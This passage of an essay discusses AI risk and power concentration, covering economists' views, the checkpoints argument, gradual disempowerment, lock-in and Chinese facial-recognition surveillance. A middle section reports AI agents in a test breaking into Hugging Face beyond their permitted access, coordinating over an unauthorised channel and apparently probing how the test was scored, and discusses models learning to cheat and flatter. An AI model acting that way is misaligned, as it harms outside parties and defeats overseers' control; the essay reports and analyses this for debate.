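His view of what AI can do has changed much more. In 2021 he saw nothing close to reasoning in AI. In August 2026 he said that people who still call it a "stochastic parrot" must have their heads in the sand, and he praised its mathematical work, saying "it's really great, the way proofs are being done". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*, also reports that he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. He now bases his forecast much more on how slowly organisations change and how unreliable AI still is at ordinary work. Other economists also expect less from AI than people in the industry do, and Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists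 and economists agree on AI?* (2026) found that the two groups still disagreed widely even when they had an incentive to agree.

The July essay also treats the fear that AI could wipe out or enslave humanity as part of the excitement that people should restrain. Slow adoption does suggest that job losses will be slow, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the risk of extinction. An AI system that is brilliant at breaking into computers but bad at handling customers would add little to average productivity and could still be very dangerous. Danger can also arise during a laboratory test, before any employer has bought the product.

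Whittaker gave a different reason for calm in 2023, saying that people could still unplug the servers. Swoboda and colleagues call this kind of reasoning the checkpoints argument. In this argument, people would have several chances to stop a dangerous system. They could refuse to build it, deny it weapons and resources, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues give little weight to the later checkpoints, because a system much cleverer than people might earn its own money or talk someone into helping it. The argument also fits poorly with Whittaker's account of power, because a handful of companies own the servers and would lose revenue by unplugging them.

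### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

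Acemoglu gives his interpretation in an essay on "distorted intelligence", *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026). Labs train models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The scores measure narrow outcomes, such as whether the model completed a task or the user approved, and a model can often raise them by cheating or flattery. Acemoglu suspects that each round of this training adds a skill but distorts the rest of the model in ways nobody can foresee. He quotes the reasoning of one agent that identified the attack as outside the scope of its task but continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it." He proposes using measures that are harder to game and limiting models to clearly defined domains, such as law.

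In the same essay he distinguishes "societal alignment", which is about whose interests AI serves, from preventing rogue superintelligence. He writes that "both certainly matter" but calls the second challenge more urgent. Five years earlier he had told readers to stop worrying about rogue superintelligence. He still finds no strong reason to think that people will lose control of the models "if they are better trained and monitored".

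The economist Joshua Gans replied on Twitter and collected the discussion in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). He points out that Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips whatever the consequences already describes a system pursuing a badly specified goal in unauthorised ways. AI safety researchers have traditionally worried about systems that are "super AND distorted". Acemoglu had opened the exchange by arguing that goal-driven behaviour is not the same as intelligence, since plants and insects show it too. This may be a fair point about the word "intelligence", but it gives little reassurance, because goal-driven behaviour can do harm without intelligence, as when locusts destroy a harvest.

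Gans is right that the explanation does not count against extinction warnings. Many of the people who give them agree that the trouble comes from training, and doubt that anyone knows how to train much more capable models properly. Most of their disagreement with Acemoglu is over his "if". The break-in shows that hundreds of agents could work together on something their developer had not authorised, which makes Whittaker's 2023 claim that the danger is largely made up harder to defend. It does not show that much more capable models will escape control for good, or that they would want to.

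The break-in also fits the critics' view that these systems are unreliable products. Gebru calls them "faulty", and a faulty system can still be dangerous. Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who discussed the attack on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* (2026) that September, had earlier proposed judging an AI system's safety for the specific conditions in which people will use it. That is close to Acemoglu's remedy. In 2025 Whittaker warned about the access people give agents to their devices. The agents in July went beyond the access OpenAI had given them, so limiting permissions helps only if agents can't get around the limits.

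Gans opposes confining AI to safe domains. He argues that such "walls on use" would discourage discovery and leave experiments to a few. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with people and "all their distortions". That works for mistakes a society can recover from, but the extinction warnings concern a mistake it could not recover from. His argument about who gets to experiment is stronger. If only large companies can get permission to work outside the walls, a rule meant to make AI safer will also give those companies more power.

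## Whether concentrated AI power would be permanent

If a safety rule gives a few companies too much power, a later government can repeal it, as long as it is still strong enough to stand up to them. Zuboff, Whittaker, Acemoglu and Johnson all write as if people can still take such power back, though they disagree about who would do it and how.

### What the scholars think could undo it

Zuboff relies on democratic law. In her 2022 paper, she argued that democracy is the only rival order with the authority to abolish the secret extraction of data and the power to enforce the ban. As Hayward summarises her view, the precedent is industrial capitalism, which societies tamed in the twentieth century through employment rights, collective bargaining and regulation.

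Some of her language sounds more final. She has written of the "prospect of muted, sanitised tyranny", and said that "we cannot have both" democracy and a surveillance society. In the 2022 paper, she expects one of the two orders to win and take over the other's functions. That could describe lock-in, but she does not say how long the winner would rule. She was still calling for abolition in July 2026, which would make little sense if she thought it was too late.

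Whittaker's remedy in 2023 was for workers to refuse to build harmful systems. The AI Now Institute, which she co-founded, also puts organised workers at the centre of its 2025 roadmap and rejects the idea that society can only watch an "inevitable" transformation. As president of Signal, Whittaker also has a technical remedy. On 20 November 2026 she announced that the app would block the AI agents that Apple and Google are building into their phones. These agents read whatever is on the screen, and Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, explains that Signal stops them by preventing screenshots inside the app. Signal had already used this method on Windows against Microsoft's Recall, which takes and stores pictures of the screen. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, notes that the block is on by default, though users can switch it off.

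Whittaker calls the remedy "incomplete". An agent might still find messages among the files on the device, and Signal cannot yet offer the new protection on Apple's Mac computers. Signal's developers have spent months investigating how the agents get their data, because the companies publish so little about it. Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to document their agents properly and give developers a simple way to opt an app out.

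Earlier she had accused operating system makers of "hollowing out" Signal's ability to guarantee privacy, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. In November she called the agents an "existential threat" to Signal and to privacy in apps like it. She does not treat the damage as irreversible. She is "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple are discussing the problem with Signal, though her optimism depends on the goodwill of companies whose power she wants to limit.

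Acemoglu and Johnson take hope from history, although progress in their examples was slow. British peasants gained no net wealth between 1100 and 1300, while better farming and building methods paid for cathedrals, according to MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023). Johnson says workers in the Industrial Revolution needed "a 100-year struggle" to get any share of the gains from textiles and railways.

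British factory workers had very little countervailing power at first. Most could not vote, and the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime to join together for higher pay. Parliament repealed those acts in 1824, gave many working men in towns the vote in 1867 and strengthened the legal status of unions in 1871. Real wages grew slowly until about 1840 and faster afterwards. Acemoglu and Johnson credit stronger labour and elected government with spreading the gains more widely.

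The timing only partly supports them. Wages began to grow faster a generation before most working men could vote, so rising productivity and new jobs, such as those on the railways, probably explain some of the improvement. If the estimates Smith cites are right, there were also few gains to share before then. But British employers needed large numbers of workers throughout this period, and without that need unions would have had no bargaining power.

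For AI, Acemoglu and Johnson propose taxes that reward employment more than automation, and public support for a wider range of research. They would also let internet users own their data, tax digital advertising and repeal Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. They warn that AI's harms to the economy and to democracy "reinforce each other", but Johnson said in 2023 that "it's not too late".

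In his 2026 book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy*, Acemoglu argues that the loss of industry harmed democracy as well as the workers who lost their jobs, because it shrank the coalition that supported democracy. He wants to expand that coalition again. In an October interview summarised in MIT News' *A Nobel-Winning Economist Has a Warning for Democrats*, he took hope from people's adaptability and from "a deep sense of fairness" that polarization, bad leaders and social media have obscured. But if he is right that losing factory jobs weakened democracy, AI that replaced most other jobs could weaken it much more.

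### If rulers no longer need people

In 2023 Acemoglu and Johnson predicted that AI would lower many people's wages but "not create a completely workless future" (quoted in Carvalho, *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, 2025). Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, considers a worse case, which he treats as a tail risk. Throughout history, the owners of capital have depended on other people's work and skill. If AI and robots ended that dependence, economic and political elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to pay everyone else a basic income.

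*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains in more detail how this could happen. People influence governments and markets deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people are protected more, though less visibly, by the fact that governments and economies cannot function without them. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore have to make what ordinary people want, because ordinary people have most of the money to spend.

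Governments have needed people too. A state funded by its citizens' taxes benefits when they are educated and productive. Its soldiers and police come from the population, so they may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. Kulveit and colleagues argue that autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

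AI could remove these needs one at a time. The state could tax the profits of AI companies instead of wages. Automated surveillance could identify a protest before it grew, and machines could do the work of police officers who might have refused to break it up. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to their citizens. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to a rival that does not, and countries face the same pressure.

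Solving one part of the problem can make another part worse. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People would no longer be poor, but they would depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of human influence "effectively irreversible" and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. They also do not assume that today's owners would stay in control, because power could pass from company heads and politicians to AI systems as decisions became too fast and complex for people to follow.

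A government that no longer needed its people might still fall apart when its leader died. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about this in a 2008 book chapter on totalitarianism, which he summarises in *What the Future Holds*. Hitler's Reich lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan thinks succession is the weak point. As long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system.

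He therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any move towards a world government, which would have no freer countries to compete with. In the chapter he put a 5% chance on a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and then lasting at least a thousand.

AI might be such a technology. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a ruler's goals exactly and run the institutions that carry them out. Software does not age, and its keepers can compare every new copy with the original. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such a regime could last for millions of years. Their claim is about what would be technically possible, and it assumes AI that reliably pursues the goals its owners choose, which the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not do.

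### Testing the remedies

The scholars' remedies work today because companies and governments need people. The table shows what would remain of each remedy if AI did most paid work and most policing.

| Remedy | What makes it work now | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Employers lose money when people stop working | Leverage for the few workers whom AI cannot replace |
| Elections | Officials, soldiers and police accept the result | A real choice, if whoever controls the machines obeys the winner |
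| Courts | Officials carry out judgments | Legal rights, if automated police and agencies follow judges' orders |
| Competition | Customers and workers can go elsewhere | Rival owners who limit one another but need few workers |
| Encryption | Devices keep other software away from messages | Private conversation, if device makers allow it |

Strikes would lose the most power if AI could do the workers' jobs, and Whittaker's call for refusal has the same weakness. Engineers at AI companies could halt a project today by walking out together, but they would lose that power once the company no longer needed them to build the next model.

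Elections might survive better than Kulveit and colleagues' theory suggests. Politicians compete for the votes of retired people, who do little paid work, and Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil. This suggests that political rights can outlast the bargaining power that helped people win them. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its soldiers and officials are still people who can refuse an unlawful order. Developers could train automated police to refuse such orders too, but anyone who controlled the training could undo this. Courts face the same difficulty, and they may also become harder to use if AI systems write laws too complex for citizens to understand, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

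Carvalho recommends competition policy, which could stop a few AI companies from absorbing much of the economy. He warns that dominant companies could punish a whole country by cutting off its access to AI, with effects much like a national strike. Competition would reduce that danger, but ten AI companies could replace workers as thoroughly as one, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed up that replacement. Rivalry between countries does more to address Caplan's fear of lasting tyranny, because a tyranny is harder to sustain when it has to keep up with freer neighbours.

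Encryption lets people organise without the government listening, which matters a great deal if surveillance is what stops them. But it gives them nothing to bargain with once they have organised. Signal's trouble with Apple and Google also shows that this remedy already depends on the companies that control people's devices, years before AI could do most work.

The argument for lock-in therefore strengthens Farrell's objection to sharing out the gains later. A parliament that can still tax AI companies, break them up and decide who commands automated weapons may be unable to do so after depending on those companies for a few decades. The argument is weaker against Acemoglu and Johnson's programme, which tries to keep workers useful from the start.

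### What AI still depends on

People who control AI also need things they cannot easily supply for themselves, including chips, electricity, skilled staff and legal permission to build. The AI Now Institute reports that local campaigns led to pauses in data-centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. Governments can also obstruct one another. In *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk*, Barnes (2026) reports on research into a Chinese company that struggled to develop predictive surveillance while US restrictions were in place.

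Kulveit and colleagues also assume that the technology keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress. A war or a long shortage of chips could interrupt it and leave companies dependent on human workers for much longer. But the argument Kulveit and colleagues make does not depend on fast progress, so a pause might only postpone the outcome they describe.

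These dependencies make permanent control harder, but they do not necessarily give power to the public. Chip makers and foreign governments can deny a ruler computing power, but they act for their own reasons and might sell it to him instead. Planning permission gives local people more direct influence, as long as the state enforces its own planning laws. AI could reduce some of the dependencies, for example by running power stations and chip factories with far fewer staff. Complete independence would require machines that could maintain and replace the whole supply chain, which is much harder than automating office work.

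### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Some evidence on surveillance predates today's AI agents. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helps Chinese local governments keep control. They matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of government purchases, including 28,023 contracts between public-security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

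The researchers first tracked quarterly purchases of facial-recognition AI in each prefecture, an administrative area below the province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely a figure usually varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore used local weather, which affects whether people go out onto the streets but which officials cannot control. They estimated how much unrest the weather would produce on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China, and measured how purchases changed with that predicted unrest alone. This gave a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

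They also tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that usually encouraged unrest did so less in places where the police had already bought more facial-recognition AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so general wealth or enthusiasm for technology probably doesn't explain this. Agencies that bought more of the technology later hired fewer police staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs, which is a small example of a government needing fewer people to keep order.

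The companies also gained. Two years after its first public-security contract in an area with high unrest, a company was producing about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. It also became three times as likely to begin exporting. Government spending on repression funded new technology, some of which the companies sold to commercial customers. Better technology could also make repression more effective.

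This is good evidence that AI can help rulers, but much weaker evidence of how long they will stay in power. The study compares places governed by the same party over seven years, so it cannot show whether that party would have lost power without facial recognition. Caplan expects such regimes to break down in a struggle over who succeeds the leader, and a camera that discourages a local protest does nothing to settle that struggle. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, and they say the cycle between repression and innovation is not inevitable. Autocrats might, for instance, discourage inventors by threatening to seize their companies.

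China's surveillance system, which is one of the world's most elaborate but still relies on human police and officials, has not stopped people from protesting either. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* cites the China Dissent Monitor, which found that incidents of public dissent kept rising while digital control became more extensive. This does not contradict the earlier study, because dissent might have risen faster without the cameras.
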